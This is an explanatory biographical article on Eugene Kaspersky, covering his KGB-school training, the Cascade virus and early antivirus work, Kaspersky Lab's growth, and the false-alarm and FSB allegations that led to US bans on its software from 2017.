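# Eugene Kaspersky: from a KGB institute to Kaspersky Lab and the bans on its software

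## What was Kaspersky trained to do, and how did he come to write antivirus software?

Eugene Kaspersky (Yevgeny Valentinovich Kaspersky in Russian) was born in 1965 in the Black Sea port of Novorossiysk. He is a Russian software engineer and the co-founder, majority owner and chief executive of the antivirus company Kaspersky Lab. He was still running it in May 2026, when the Russian magazine Ekspert (2026) reported that he meant to devote at least another decade to it. Kaspersky began writing antivirus software, which finds and removes malicious programs, as a sideline in the last years of the Soviet Union, while he was an officer at a military research institute.

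### The KGB school and the army

Kaspersky's family moved to Moscow when he was nine. He won second prize in a children's mathematics competition and spent his last two years of secondary school in a programme for gifted pupils affiliated with Moscow State University, according to the Infosecurity Magazine interview *Eugene Kaspersky*. The programme was the Kolmogorov boarding school, which specialised in physics and mathematics. Alexey De-Monderik, later one of his partners, studied there with him.

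At sixteen, Kaspersky entered a five-year course at the Technical Faculty of the KGB Higher School in Moscow, and he graduated in 1987. The faculty taught cryptography, the mathematics of codes. It later became the Institute of Cryptography, Telecommunications and Computer Science, which is now part of the academy of the FSB, the KGB's main domestic successor.

Kaspersky describes the place in milder terms. In *A practical guide to making up a sensation* (2015), a blog post answering the news agency Bloomberg, he wrote that he had studied mathematics at a school sponsored by the atomic energy ministry, the defence ministry, the space agency and the KGB. This may well be accurate about the school's funding, and it would help to explain why a graduate went to work for the Defence Ministry, but it is a poor guide to who ran the school. A former instructor who taught Kaspersky there said in an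 interview for Moscow State University's computing faculty that the school was then called the fourth faculty of the KGB's Higher School. He lectured in a green military uniform. He also recalled that a good half of the teachers came from the university, which makes Kaspersky's praise for the mathematics believable. Critics in the US Congress held the schooling against him in 2017.

By his own account, Kaspersky never became the specialist his course was meant to produce. He told Infosecurity Magazine that he was not clever enough for cryptology. Computerworld's *The Grill*, a profile based on an interview with him, says that only five of more than a hundred students made the cut. He joked that the rest became software engineers or "went crazy".

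After graduating, he went to a scientific institute of the Ministry of Defence. Kaspersky Lab (2017) maintains that his military experience was limited to software engineering there. He told the trade magazine PCR, in *We talk to the founder of global security giant Kaspersky Lab* (2010), that he was an officer in a "special calculation centre" with 80 engineers and antiquated mainframes, and that the first personal computers arrived in the late 1980s. He does not say what the centre calculated. *Russia's Top Cyber Sleuth Foils US Spies, Helps Kremlin Pals*, Noah Shachtman's 2012 profile for Wired, republished by the Brookings Institution, reports that Kaspersky would not say what he had done in the army or exactly what he had studied, explaining, "That was top-secret, so I don't remember."

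Accounts of his rank differ. Computerworld describes him as a former senior lieutenant in the Ministry of Defence, while the IT History Society's *Yevgeny Valentinovich Kaspersky* calls him a "Major of the KGB". The second claim is hard to believe. The entry cites no sources and lists its author as unknown. Kaspersky was also discharged about four years after graduating, whereas the instructor who taught him left the KGB school as a major after eleven years on its staff. Senior lieutenant is one step above the rank at which Soviet graduate officers normally started, which is about what one would expect after four years.

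Whether he served in military intelligence is less clear. Shachtman wrote that the army commissioned him as an intelligence officer. *Meet Eugene Kaspersky*, a 2013 profile in Australia's Bendigo Advertiser, says he worked in "strategic operations and intelligence" at the institute. In March 2015 Bloomberg called him a former KGB employee, which he denied, according to *Kapersky Lab Bloomberg Report* in International Business Times. He said Bloomberg then changed the text to say that he had worked for Russian military intelligence, which he also denied.

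The denials are explicit, and none of the accounts that contradict them cites a service record. But the employer Kaspersky names does not rule out intelligence work, because the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, was part of the defence establishment. A programmer at a ministry institute could have written software for the GRU without being a spy. In his long reply to the Wired profile, *What Wired Is Not Telling You*, Kaspersky complained of dozens of misquotes and mistakes and mocked the notion that he was a spy, but he did not dispute the sentence about his commission. That may be weak evidence that the sentence was accurate, though he had plenty else to be angry about. There is very little evidence that the KGB employed him. He may have held a technical post that served military intelligence, but this is unproven.

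### Cascade

Kaspersky's fullest account of the autumn of 1989 is in *If I had a dollar for every time I've been asked* (2019). He had read about computer viruses in a Soviet magazine and warned his managers that the office machines needed checking. He got hold of a floppy disk with two antivirus programs, VIRUSCAN by the American John McAfee and ANTI-KOT by the Moscow programmer Oleg Kotik. He ran a check every week or so, and one day ANTI-KOT detected a virus called Cascade. He cleaned the machine, kept a copy of one infected file and took it apart when he had time.

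Another man's program found Cascade, the virus that started Kaspersky's antivirus career, but he leaves this out of shorter accounts. In the first of his 2020 memoir posts, *Cyber-yesteryear*, he says only that he "discovered" a 1,704-byte version of the virus on an Olivetti M24 in October 1989.

The Cascade virus attacked COM files, the simplest kind of program under MS-DOS, which was then the standard PC operating system. This description comes from a May 1990 report by the US National Computer Security Association, preserved on CD-ROM as *Cascade Virus* (The Hacker's Encyclopedia, 1998).

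1. Cascade added itself to the end of the file, which grew by 1,701 or 1,704 bytes depending on the version. It saved the program's first three bytes inside its own body and put a jump to the virus in their place.
2. When somebody started the program, the jump led to the virus. Its first 35 bytes were plain code, which decrypted everything after them.
3. The virus then stayed in the computer's memory and infected every COM program that the user ran.
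4. On certain dates, and with certain kinds of monitor, it made the letters on the screen drop to the bottom.

The virus was decrypted by eight bytes of code, written in hexadecimal as 31 34 31 24 46 4C 75 F8. They tell a PC's processor, roughly, to combine the data at the current position with that position's address, combine the result with a counter, move on one byte, lower the counter by one, and repeat until the counter reaches zero. The combining operation is exclusive-or, which restores the original data when applied twice with the same numbers. In the 1,701-byte version, the counter started at 1,666, the length of the virus minus its 35 unencrypted bytes. Because the virus sat at the end of its host program, the addresses depended on the host's length, so the encrypted parts looked nothing alike in two infected programs of different lengths.

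The falling letters were harmless in themselves, but the 1990 report warns that a user who panicked and switched off the computer could damage files. It compares the letters to characters pinned to the screen that drop, with sound effects, as someone pulls out the pins one at a time. They fell only on a machine with a CGA or VGA monitor, and only when its date was between September and December of either 1980 or 1988. Machines without a clock often defaulted to 1980. Kaspersky's Olivetti had CGA graphics, but if its clock was right and his copy of the virus kept the original dates, October 1989 was a year too late for him to see the letters fall. This fits his story that a routine scan revealed the virus.

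To cure a file, a program has to reverse the infection by decrypting the virus's body, finding the three saved bytes, putting them back at the front of the file and cutting off the tail. It also has to deal with the copy in memory, or that copy will reinfect the cleaned program the next time it runs. To learn where in the encrypted body the three bytes were, Kaspersky disassembled the virus, turning its machine code back into readable instructions. He then wrote a disinfection program and shared it with colleagues and friends.

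### Signatures, updates and access

Cascade's encrypted body changed from file to file, but its decryption routine did not, which makes the virus fairly easy to detect, according to the company's encyclopedia entry *Cascade virus*. Antivirus software can use a fixed stretch of code like this, called a signature, to recognise a known piece of malware. The 1990 report gives a signature for Cascade consisting of 34 of the unencrypted bytes at the start of the virus or, for a quicker search, just the eight bytes of the decryption loop. Virus Bulletin (1989), a British periodical, published a table of signatures in its September 1989 issue, and readers could search their disks for them by hand with an ordinary disk utility. A scanner searches for every signature on its list automatically.

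The method finds only what is already on the list. Keith Jackson wrote in the same issue that new viruses will always evade it. Old ones will too, after a little editing. F-Secure's *Cascade* counts about forty members of the family. In one of them, called YAP, somebody had switched two instructions in the decryption routine, apparently to evade one scanner. Swapping the two exclusive-or steps, for instance, would change the pattern but not the result. Virus Bulletin reported a similar case on the Macintosh, where anyone with a binary editor could turn an old virus into a new strain within minutes, and version 1.0 of a commercial product missed the latest one. A scanner therefore needs a steady supply of new signatures, and its maker needs people who analyze viruses full time.

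Antivirus software also needs access to the whole computer. In 1989 this took no special permission, since any program on a PC could reach every part of the hard disk, as Jackson pointed out, and that was much of the reason viruses spread so well. Later operating systems isolated programs from one another, so antivirus software needed a way around that isolation. It must read every file, including the system's own, inspect memory, intervene when a program starts, and alter or delete whatever it finds infected. It must also accept frequent new instructions from its maker without the owner checking them.

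By 2012, according to Shachtman, customers who had joined the Kaspersky Security Network, the company's cloud service, were also automatically sending it encrypted samples of suspicious programs that their scanner did not recognise. The servers compared each sample with lists of known good and bad software, then examined its behaviour, and passed the few that remained to a human analyst. A new signature could reach tens of millions of users within minutes. Shachtman noted that American rivals worked in much the same way.

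### Out of the army and into KAMI

Kaspersky began collecting viruses and updating his own utility, -V, to recognise them. According to the 1989 history in the company's encyclopedia, he detected a second virus, Vacsina, with the first version of -V a month after Cascade. But in his memoir, Kaspersky says a colleague, Alexander Ivakhin, found the second virus his team came across. The oldest surviving copy of the program dates from 12 September 1990 and is named -V34, after the 34 viruses it could recognise. It worked with a mouse, which was unusual, and had a "resident guard" that stayed in memory to watch for infections.

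A friend who ran one of the new private cooperatives invited him to clean its computers and at first paid him with a box of floppy disks. Around the end of 1990, the cooperative signed two contracts, one to protect computers that a Kiev firm was importing from Bulgaria and the other to license his technology for an office software system. His share was enough to buy a used car. He told PCR that he was still an army officer at the time and decided in 1990 that he had to choose.

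Leaving the service was "almost not possible," Kaspersky told Shachtman, because an officer had to go to jail, fall ill or prove himself extremely incompetent. According to Wired, a former instructor from the KGB school, whose company sold everything from athletic shoes to PCs, obtained the discharge and gave him a job, though Kaspersky would not say how the instructor arranged his release. In the Bendigo Advertiser's simpler account, he thought it over for half a year, asked for early dismissal and got it.

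In the second instalment of his memoir, *Cyber-yesteryear*, Kaspersky describes himself in 1991 as a freelance virus analyst without customers. He writes that three private companies made him offers, and that he chose KAMI because Alexey Remizov, the head of its computer department, showed him to a desk and gave him an advance within two days, while the others were still suggesting a meeting. He remembers that KAMI raised its capital by selling Indian shoes and chocolate biscuits, and that its first office was in a kindergarten. He does not mention his discharge, that he had recently been an officer, or that anyone at KAMI had taught him.

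The profile is the better source on this point, and it has outside support. The instructor who spoke to Moscow State University left the KGB school in 1991 to become director of information technology at KAMI, so at least one of Kaspersky's teachers made the same move in the same year. He may be the man Shachtman meant, though more than one teacher could have gone. The detail about the shoes also matches. Both versions can be true if a former teacher helped Kaspersky leave the army and KAMI then made the quickest offer. How an officer who had done secret work got his release remains unexplained.

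### AVP

KAMI gave Kaspersky an "Anti-Virus Department" with two employees, and his first task was to fire them both. De-Monderik, his friend from the Kolmogorov school, joined in October 1991, and Vadim Bogdanov, who had his own antivirus project, Anti-Ape, joined around April 1992. Kaspersky analysed the viruses, De-Monderik designed the interface, and Bogdanov wrote the utilities and the part that stayed in memory and blocked suspicious behaviour.

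In 1992 they released AntiViral Toolkit Pro, or AVP. Its main novelty was a separate database of signatures, which users could update without reinstalling the program. Updates travelled over FidoNet, an amateur network of computers linked by telephone. The database also held small pieces of code for finding and removing particular viruses when a fixed pattern was not enough. Kaspersky calls the external database a world first, but Shachtman, describing what seems to be the same design, says only that the team was among the first.

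AVP could also handle polymorphic viruses, which avoided Cascade's weakness by changing their decryption routine from copy to copy. The program ran a suspect file's code on a simulated processor and let the virus decrypt itself there. Kaspersky says no other antivirus product had done this. He did not patent any of it because he lacked the money and know-how.

Hardly anyone bought it. Russia had almost no market for legitimate software, Kaspersky recalls in the third instalment of *Cyber-yesteryear*, and a shared stand at the CeBIT trade fair in Hannover in 1992 brought in very little. That summer Virus Bulletin ran an article about the team, "The Russians Are Coming", which mentioned 18 programmers, although there were only three. Kaspersky earned his living from piecework for Sophos, a British antivirus company, which sent him new viruses and paid about five dollars for each signature he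 sent back.

The change began around the turn of 1994, when Vesselin Bontchev, a researcher at the University of Hamburg's Virus Test Center, asked for a copy of the program. Kaspersky mistakenly named the file AVP.ZIP instead of ATP.ZIP, and the program kept the name AVP. That spring and summer the university ran 32 antivirus products against about 16,000 infected files and counted how many each one detected. AVP came first in the results published on 19 June 1994. These figures come from Kaspersky's memoir. Results in this kind of test depend on the breadth of a product's signature collection and the skill of the people who build it, the two things his small team had spent its time on. They show little about speed or ease of use.

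Foreign distributors began to call, and by December 1994 AVP had eight partners abroad. Kaspersky had been drafting the contracts himself, a job he says doesn't suit a mathematician, until his then wife Natalya moved from KAMI's sales department to take charge of sales, contracts and accounts. Some of the partners cheated. The standard contract gave the team almost no way to check what the partners sold, and one honest distributor pointed this out, but the team kept the contract because they saw no other way into foreign markets. Kaspersky went on writing signatures for Sophos until December 1996. The next year he, Natalya and De-Monderik left KAMI to start their own company.

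## How did Kaspersky Lab grow, and what was his part in it?

In 1996, according to Kaspersky, KAMI's owners divided it into several independent firms. The antivirus department left a year later. The team knew almost nothing about company law, so a former neighbour prepared the papers. Kaspersky Lab's registration certificate is dated 26 June 1997.

Published accounts name two to four founders. AFP's *US private equity to take stake in Russia's Kaspersky Lab* (2011) mentions only Eugene and Natalya, Shachtman adds De-Monderik, and others also include Vadim Bogdanov. Four seems right, since all four owned shares at the start. Eugene had 50%, the programmers De-Monderik and Bogdanov had 20% each, and Natalya had 10%.

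The company's name was Natalya's idea. Kaspersky says he did not want his surname used, but she argued that people already knew it from his articles and talks, so using it would save money on advertising. He couldn't think of a better name when she told him to come up with one.

For the company's first decade, Natalya ran the business as chief executive, while Eugene headed research and was its public face. She handled sales and finance, and he classified new malware himself, according to Shachtman. One of his researchers, Aleks Gostev, recalled that a typical analyst got through about 100 samples a day, while Kaspersky got through 300. The couple divorced in 1998 but hid it for a couple of years to avoid unsettling the staff and the market.

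### Licences, CIH and the rouble

At first the company's income came largely from licensing its engine, the part of an antivirus program that opens files and checks them against the signature database. Other vendors built the engine into products they sold under their own names. The German company G-Data was the first to sign up, in 1995 or 1996 (Kaspersky gives both dates), and remained a customer until 2008.

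Data Fellows, a Finnish company later renamed F-Secure, was a more important licensee. Viruses that infected Microsoft Word documents had appeared in August 1995, and antivirus makers struggled with Word's complicated file format. Andrey Krukov, a programmer on Kaspersky's team, found an efficient way to handle these viruses, and he and Kaspersky took it to a conference in Brighton in autumn 1996. The meetings they had arranged were unsuccessful. Then an American firm tried to hire them, offering houses, cars and large salaries. They declined but were still grinning as they crossed the hotel lobby, where people from Data Fellows noticed them and started a conversation.

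The contract that followed gave Data Fellows rights to the team's technology and source code. It barred the team from licensing the engine to anyone else except G-Data, and from developing internet products or management systems for large companies. Kaspersky calls it "pure technological slavery" and says the business would not have survived without it. The last restrictions did not end until the summer of 2006.

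Money was still short. Kaspersky remembers having to find the money for 15 salaries a month in 1997, though other accounts put the staff at 13. Data Fellows had not started paying yet, although it lent them money. Wages came late, and when Natalya returned from lunch one day, a group of employees met her with placards reading "We really want beer!"

The team had meanwhile built an engine that was much easier to license. Before 1996, each operating system needed its own version of the engine and the database, because the database contained executable code. The new engine, AVP3, used the same program and database on any Intel-based computer, and it came as a separate module that other vendors could embed. The company used it, with few changes, for about a decade. More than 120 companies eventually licensed Kaspersky Lab's technology.

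In June 1998 a virus called CIH, or Chernobyl, spread around the world. It stayed in Windows' memory and infected executable files when they were opened. Kaspersky (2020), in *Cyber-yesteryear, pt. 8*, says that his company was almost the only one with a product that could cure an infected computer as well as detect the virus, and that websites everywhere linked to it. By his dates, the company's Finnish and German licensing deals came before the virus, so CIH can only have helped with later contracts, although some histories credit it with those two.

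Two months after CIH, Russia defaulted on its debt and the rouble collapsed. The weak rouble was very good for Kaspersky Lab, because foreign partners paid it in advance in dollars, pounds and yen while it paid its costs in roubles. It used part of the gain to hire experienced managers, including commercial, technical and finance directors. In 1999 it opened its first foreign office, in Cambridge, England.

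In Russia, Kaspersky Lab overtook DialogScience, which had dominated the market, mainly because Kaspersky Lab had a Windows version of its program when DialogScience still had only an MS-DOS one. Pirates helped by selling copies on market stalls and recommending the program to their customers. Kaspersky Lab (2000) claimed that it had more than half of Russian users in 1999, citing "official statistics" that it did not identify.

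### Retail sales and the travelling salesman

Revenue grew by 280% between 1998 and 2000, and by 2000 almost 60% of it came from abroad.

| Year | Revenue | Staff and users |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | more than $1 million | 13 staff |
| 2000 | – | 65 staff |
| 2001 | about $7 million | – |
| 2006 | more than $67 million | – |
| 2009 | $391 million | – |
| 2012 | about $600 million | 300 million users |
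| 2013 | $667 million (unaudited) | – |
| 2015 | – | more than 2,800 staff, 400 million users |

Shachtman's figure of 300 million users includes everyone who used Microsoft, Cisco and Juniper Networks products that contained Kaspersky code. Many of those people had presumably never chosen Kaspersky or heard of it.

Retail was the other source of growth. By 2007 the company led the German retail market. Reuters reported in 2014 that Steve Orenberg, who joined in about 2004, had persuaded US chains such as Best Buy to promote an unknown Russian brand alongside Symantec's Norton and McAfee. Worldwide retail sales reached almost 4.5 million copies a year by 2010, nearly as many as Symantec and McAfee sold together, according to Forbes figures cited by Shachtman.

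Kaspersky's own promotion supported the company's growth. His first speech to an English-speaking audience, at a London trade show in the late 1990s, drew two journalists, both from Virus Bulletin and already familiar with his work. By 2008 he was visiting 20 to 30 countries a year. He appeared in television commercials with Jackie Chan, his company sponsored Ferrari's Formula One team, and he flew reporters, analysts and officials to conferences in places like Cancun. It is hard to say how many copies this sold, but a security company needs strangers to trust it with their computers, and few of its rivals had a founder whom customers could recognise.

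### Chief executive

In August 2007 the company set up a nine-member board with Natalya as its chairman and made Eugene chief executive. Kaspersky Lab (2007) said that all the shareholders supported these changes. By another account, he forced her out of day-to-day management after a long falling-out. In October she took over InfoWatch, a Kaspersky Lab offshoot that made software to prevent data leaks.

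The new board included the heads of several foreign offices, and in December it divided the company's international business into five regions. Kaspersky said he wanted the company to be among the world's top three antivirus developers within three years and to prepare for a stock market listing, but he achieved neither goal. The market research firm IDC still ranked the company fourth in 2012 and 2013.

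Kaspersky Lab's revenue figures imply average growth of about 57% a year from 2001 to 2006 and about 80% a year from 2006 to 2009. The first figure is somewhat below the "more than 70%" that Natalya claimed in 2007. She deserves some of the credit for the faster growth after 2006, because the distribution deals behind it began while she was in charge. Growth later slowed to 3% in 2012 and 6% in 2013.

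In January 2011, with a stock market listing in prospect, the American private equity firm General Atlantic agreed to buy 20% of Kaspersky Lab for $200 million, valuing the company at $1 billion, according to The Moscow Times' *Kaspersky Gets U.S. Investor* (2011). AFP reported at the time that the company expected to stay private for about three years, after which a listing would be the "next natural step". In July Kaspersky became chairman as well as chief executive.

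On 3 February 2012 Kaspersky Lab announced that it would buy back General Atlantic's shares (Kaspersky Lab, 2012). Kaspersky had changed his mind about taking the company public. "You don't have to report to anybody else but yourself," he said of private ownership, in remarks Tech Monitor took from Reuters. He also argued that public companies were too bureaucratic for a business that had to react quickly to new threats, according to EWDN's *Kaspersky Lab drops IPO plan to remain “flexible”*.

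Evgeny Buyakin, the chief operating officer, resigned in 2011, and Natalya sold her remaining shares at about the same time. Both told Reuters that they did so partly out of disappointment over the abandoned listing. In 2014 Orenberg left, along with the chief technology officer, Nikolay Grebennikov, and several other executives. Kaspersky spoke of a disagreement over American strategy, but Orenberg would not say what the disagreement was about.

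Kaspersky may have been right that going public would have slowed the company down. But a listing would also have brought audited public accounts and outside shareholders. Without one, he was chairman, chief executive and majority owner, and outsiders had to rely largely on what the company said about itself.

### What happens to an unknown file

By 2012 the company had about 200 virus researchers, most of them in a converted electronics factory in Moscow. They could not have examined by hand everything that arrived, and the Kaspersky Security Network (KSN), which then had some 50 million members, did most of the sorting. When a member's scanner sent in a suspicious file, according to Shachtman, it went through these steps:

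1. The servers looked it up in a list of 300 million trusted software objects and another of 94 million malicious ones.
2. If it was on neither list, an automated system examined what the program did. Changing the computer's settings without permission was a bad sign, and so was constantly contacting a remote server.
3. If that didn't settle the matter, a human analyst worked out the program's function, such as stealing passwords or downloading more malware, and proposed a signature for the next update to all users.

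A suspicious file found on one member's computer can be used to protect everyone else. The company also gets an archive of such files from computers worldwide, which is useful for much more than routine updates.

### Flame and Equation Group

The archive was particularly useful to the Global Research and Analysis Team (GReAT), which investigates unusual attacks. The team assisted the FSB with criminal cases and helped Microsoft take down Kelihos, a network of hijacked computers that had sent up to 3.8 billion spam messages a day. GReAT became famous for exposing government spyware.

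Sergey Ulasen discovered the Stuxnet worm in 2010, before he joined Kaspersky Lab in August 2011 (Kaspersky, 2011, *The Man Who Found Stuxnet*). People often wrongly credit the company with finding the American-Israeli worm, which wrecked nearly a thousand Iranian centrifuges.

The company discovered Flame itself. In May 2012 Hamadoun Touré, head of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, called Kaspersky and Gostev to Geneva. He told them that a virus was erasing data at Iran's oil and gas ministry and asked them to investigate. Back in Moscow, GReAT searched old reports from customers' machines and noticed a file named ~DEB93D.tmp. The file led the team to malware on 417 customers' computers, 398 of them in the Middle East, including 185 in Iran.

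The researchers found about 20 modules. One switched on the computer's microphone and recorded the sound. Another collected files, especially technical and architectural drawings, and a third uploaded the collected data to anonymous servers. The module that infected other machines had the file name Flame. None of the modules Shachtman describes erased anything, so this may not have been the malware the team was looking for.

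The company announced Flame on 28 May, within weeks of the meeting in Geneva. Some of the computers had been infected since 2010, but nobody had analysed the file in depth. KSN could collect evidence of a new attack without anyone recognising it, if the malware looked ordinary enough.

GReAT's researchers judged Flame too complex for ordinary criminals and thought a government was probably behind it. In June they reported that part of an early 2009 version of Stuxnet was a Flame plugin, which meant the teams behind the two programs had cooperated at least once, according to Zawya (2012). The Washington Post then confirmed that Flame, too, was part of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran.

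In 2015 GReAT exposed Equation Group, a team of hackers with exceptionally advanced spyware. Outside experts linked the group to the US National Security Agency. One of its tools could rewrite the software built into a hard drive, so wiping the disk did not remove the infection. These investigations gave Kaspersky Lab a reputation among security researchers that few antivirus companies had. The Moscow company had now twice exposed what appeared to be American intelligence operations.

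### The false-alarm allegation

In August 2015 Reuters reported claims by two anonymous former employees that Kaspersky Lab had secretly tricked rivals' products into treating harmless files as malware. They said the practice had gone on intermittently for more than ten years, peaking from 2009 to 2013, and that Eugene Kaspersky had ordered some of the attacks himself. They also said he was angry with competitors who copied his company's detections instead of doing their own research.

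Other antivirus companies did copy Kaspersky Lab's verdicts. In 2010 Kaspersky Lab openly ran an experiment with VirusTotal, a service that collects verdicts on suspicious files and shares them among antivirus companies. Kaspersky Lab labelled ten harmless files as malicious, and within a week and a half up to 14 other companies had done the same.

The alleged sabotage exploited the same habit in a more damaging way. Engineers would insert malicious code into a common, legitimate file and submit it anonymously to VirusTotal. Rival products would start flagging the doctored version. If it looked enough like the original, they would flag the original too, and might disable a file that customers needed.

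Somebody was certainly doctoring files to make antivirus programs flag legitimate code. In 2013 Microsoft's antivirus program quarantined legitimate printer code because it resembled a doctored copy, and Microsoft later found thousands of altered files. AVG, a Czech rival, received waves of them for about four years. But Reuters had no evidence tying Kaspersky Lab to the printer incident, and Kaspersky Lab said the same kind of attack had hit its own products in 2012.

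Kaspersky called the story "complete BS" (Krebs, 2015), and Kaspersky Lab (2015) denied ever running such a secret campaign. Two weeks later, Reuters described emails that it attributed to Kaspersky, in a story reprinted as The Moscow Times' *Russia's Kaspersky Threatened to 'Rub Out' Rival, E-mail Shows*. In one from July 2009, he complained that AVG was poaching his staff and wrote of a growing desire "to smack them with their falses". In another, from October, he said the company would "DEFINITELY" use this method, which had already worked against a competitor in China in 2002 and 2003, according to the email.

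The company answered that the emails "may not be legitimate" and that Reuters had taken statements out of context. These defences fit together poorly, because the second implies that the emails are real, and in neither does the company say that he did not write them. If the emails are genuine, they are strong evidence that he wanted to do this to AVG and believed his company had done it before, but they do not show that anyone carried out the plan. The allegation remains unproven, but it is harder to dismiss than when it rested on two anonymous sources.

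### A treaty and an Internet passport

Kaspersky also used his growing fame to argue for an international treaty banning cyberweapons such as Stuxnet and Flame, much as treaties ban chemical and biological weapons. Such a treaty would be hard to enforce without some way to prove who had broken it. His own researchers could tell that a government had probably built Flame, but not which one. American newspapers established that through sources in Washington.

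His other proposal was an "Internet passport". Parts of the network would admit only people who had proved their identity, to keep anonymous hackers from reaching a nuclear plant, for example. In a 2012 interview he described three zones. Voting, banking and other critical transactions would require an ID, some sites would check only the visitor's age, and blogs and other places for free speech would require neither.

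The main objection was that a register connecting online identities to real people would threaten privacy, because it would tempt both thieves and governments. Some security experts predicted a disaster. Kaspersky answered that advertisers, search engines and governments already track everyone, and that privacy now exists only in places like the jungle or the middle of Siberia. He also suggested that a trusted intermediary could hold the real names and reveal them only when it suspected wrongdoing.

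The intermediary would shield people from the websites they visit, but somebody would still have to keep the register, and thieves would still want it. Having lost much of their privacy doesn't mean people should give up the rest. A passport might not even have stopped Flame, since malware on an authorised person's computer can often act as that person.

Shachtman also had a political objection. Kaspersky told him there was "too much freedom" on sites like Facebook, where people could manipulate crowds anonymously. Nikolai Patrushev, Putin's security adviser and a former head of the FSB, made nearly the same argument in 2012, a few months after protesters used social networks to organise large demonstrations in Moscow.

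## Why did the United States and European states turn against his software from 2017?

In September 2017 the American government ordered its civilian agencies to remove Kaspersky's software, and several European governments later acted against it too. None of them published proof that he or his company had spied for Russia. They argued that the Russian state could turn the software into a spying tool with or without his help. By 2017, five years of press reports about his ties to the FSB had made this argument easier to believe.

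### Reporting on the FSB

Shachtman's 2012 Wired profile, which Brookings republished, described the company's regular work for the FSB. Kaspersky's staff had trained FSB agents in digital forensics, the recovery of evidence from computers. In 2007 agents brought seized machines and hard drives to the company's headquarters, where its researchers worked on them for a month. The case led to the arrest of two virus writers, and Patrushev, who then ran the FSB, emailed his thanks. Kaspersky spoke of "very good relations" with the FSB's cybersecurity department, which had helped free his kidnapped son in 2011.

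Much of this came from Kaspersky and his employees, speaking on the record. A more damaging claim, that a substantial part of the company was "intimately involved with the FSB", came from an unnamed figure in Russia's technology industry. Shachtman conceded that Symantec and McAfee did similar work for the FBI. But he found it hard to name a case in which Kaspersky had worked against the Kremlin, whereas Symantec had investigated Stuxnet, an American operation.

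He did find one case in which Kaspersky seemed to ignore attacks. On the eve of Russia's parliamentary elections in December 2011, attackers took down the sites of independent media and an election watchdog by flooding them with traffic. Kaspersky tweeted that his company had detected no attacks. The next day he wrote that it had detected some, but that many of the sites might have had technical trouble or too many visitors. Andrei Soldatov, a journalist whose own site was hit, accused him of deliberately siding with the Kremlin. Kaspersky replied that his company had asked victims to come forward and had then confirmed some of the attacks. He also wrote that it gave police and security services, including the FBI and the FSB, its expertise and "nothing more".

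In March 2015, Bloomberg cited six unnamed current and former employees who said that Kaspersky Lab had helped Russian intelligence with data from its customers, according to The Moscow Times' *Global Cyber Security Firm Kaspersky Denies KGB Ties*. They said that people close to the military or the intelligence services had replaced senior managers since 2012. Bloomberg also reported that Eugene Kaspersky went to a weekly sauna with a group that included intelligence officers, and that his researchers exposed Western spying while ignoring Russia's.

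Kaspersky replied that he did go to the sauna with colleagues and that intelligence officers might have been in the building, but that he didn't know them. He said Igor Chekunov, the chief legal officer whom Bloomberg linked to the KGB, had done two years of compulsory service as a border guard when the KGB ran the border force. He denied that his investigators had remote access to users' personal data, and said he had no reason to risk a $700 million business.

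Kaspersky's best answer was a list of about ten spying campaigns that his company had exposed and that outside observers attributed to Russia, among them Red October, MiniDuke and Epic Turla. The reports are public and refute the charge that he investigated only the West, but they don't show what happened to customers' data.

In July 2017 Bloomberg reported on internal emails about a secret project for the FSB, a defence against flooding attacks of the kind seen in 2011. The company said it had never received a request for such a project. Kaspersky (2017), in *How Bloomberg just edited an agricultural newspaper*, added that a search of the archives had found an email that might be the one in question. It contained the word "Lubyanka", which he said meant the Russian cyber-police. The more obvious reading is the FSB, because its headquarters are on Lubyanka Square and Russians commonly call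 the agency by that name.

In December 2016, Russian authorities arrested Ruslan Stoyanov, a senior Kaspersky Lab employee and former police cybercrime officer, along with Sergey Mikhaylov, an FSB officer and deputy head of the country's leading anti-cybercrime unit, according to Krebs on Security (2017). The company said the charges concerned the time before it hired Stoyanov in 2012. The arrest suggests that working for Kaspersky gave little protection from the Russian state.

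Kaspersky Lab's cooperation with the FSB on criminal cases is well established, largely from the company's own account. The claim that it gave the agency customers' data for spying rests on unnamed sources. The company's usual denial, that it has no "inappropriate ties with any government" (Kaspersky Lab, 2017), rejects the spying claim but leaves room for cooperation on criminal cases.

### The Department of Homeland Security's case

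Jeanette Manfra, an assistant secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, gave Congress the government's reasons in November 2017. *Implementation of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) Binding Operational Directive* (Manfra, 2017) listed three concerns: ties between some Kaspersky officials and Russian intelligence, Russian laws that can compel a company to help, and the broad access that all antivirus software has.

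The evidence on ties was mostly the reporting described above, along with Kaspersky's schooling at a KGB institute and his colleagues' careers. In its first lawsuit, Kaspersky Lab (2017) complained that DHS had relied on uncorroborated news stories, several with anonymous sources. Manfra had told Congress that she could not make a judgement from press reports. DHS also had classified information, which the public can't assess.

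The legal concern is better supported. The 2018 opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* describes DHS's reading of Russian law. On that reading, the FSB can compel companies to assist it, require them to install hardware or software that it needs, and intercept everything that crosses Russian networks. It can also place its officers inside a company if the company agrees. Kaspersky Lab needs FSB licences to do business, so the agency could make them conditional on cooperation. Peter Maggs, a law professor at the University of Illinois, supported this reading in a report for DHS.

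The company answered that these duties fall on every firm operating in Russia, that the FSB can make requests only for specified purposes, and that a firm can challenge them in court. American companies need the same licences, and the US Treasury has expressly allowed them to apply. This is a good reply to the suggestion that the licences reveal an unusually close relationship, but it does little to answer the worry about compulsion, because the law still binds Kaspersky Lab, which has its headquarters and many of its engineers in Moscow.

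Whoever controls antivirus software also controls its access to the whole computer. DHS's experts said the maker could abuse this access by copying a file on the pretext of checking it for malware, sending malicious code disguised as an update, or leaving out a protection that the customer needed. Kaspersky Lab correctly pointed out that its rivals' products work the same way and that DHS had shown no technical flaw peculiar to its own. But DHS objected to the combination of this access with Russian law, which did not apply to most of the company's rivals in the same way.

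Sean Kanuck, an expert witness before a House subcommittee, said the company could give Russia access passively, without any "willful complicity", so the argument does not depend on Kaspersky being dishonest. Robert Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator, said more bluntly that the company "must collaborate with the FSB", as Seldin reported in *US Orders Federal Agencies to Remove Kaspersky Products* (2017).

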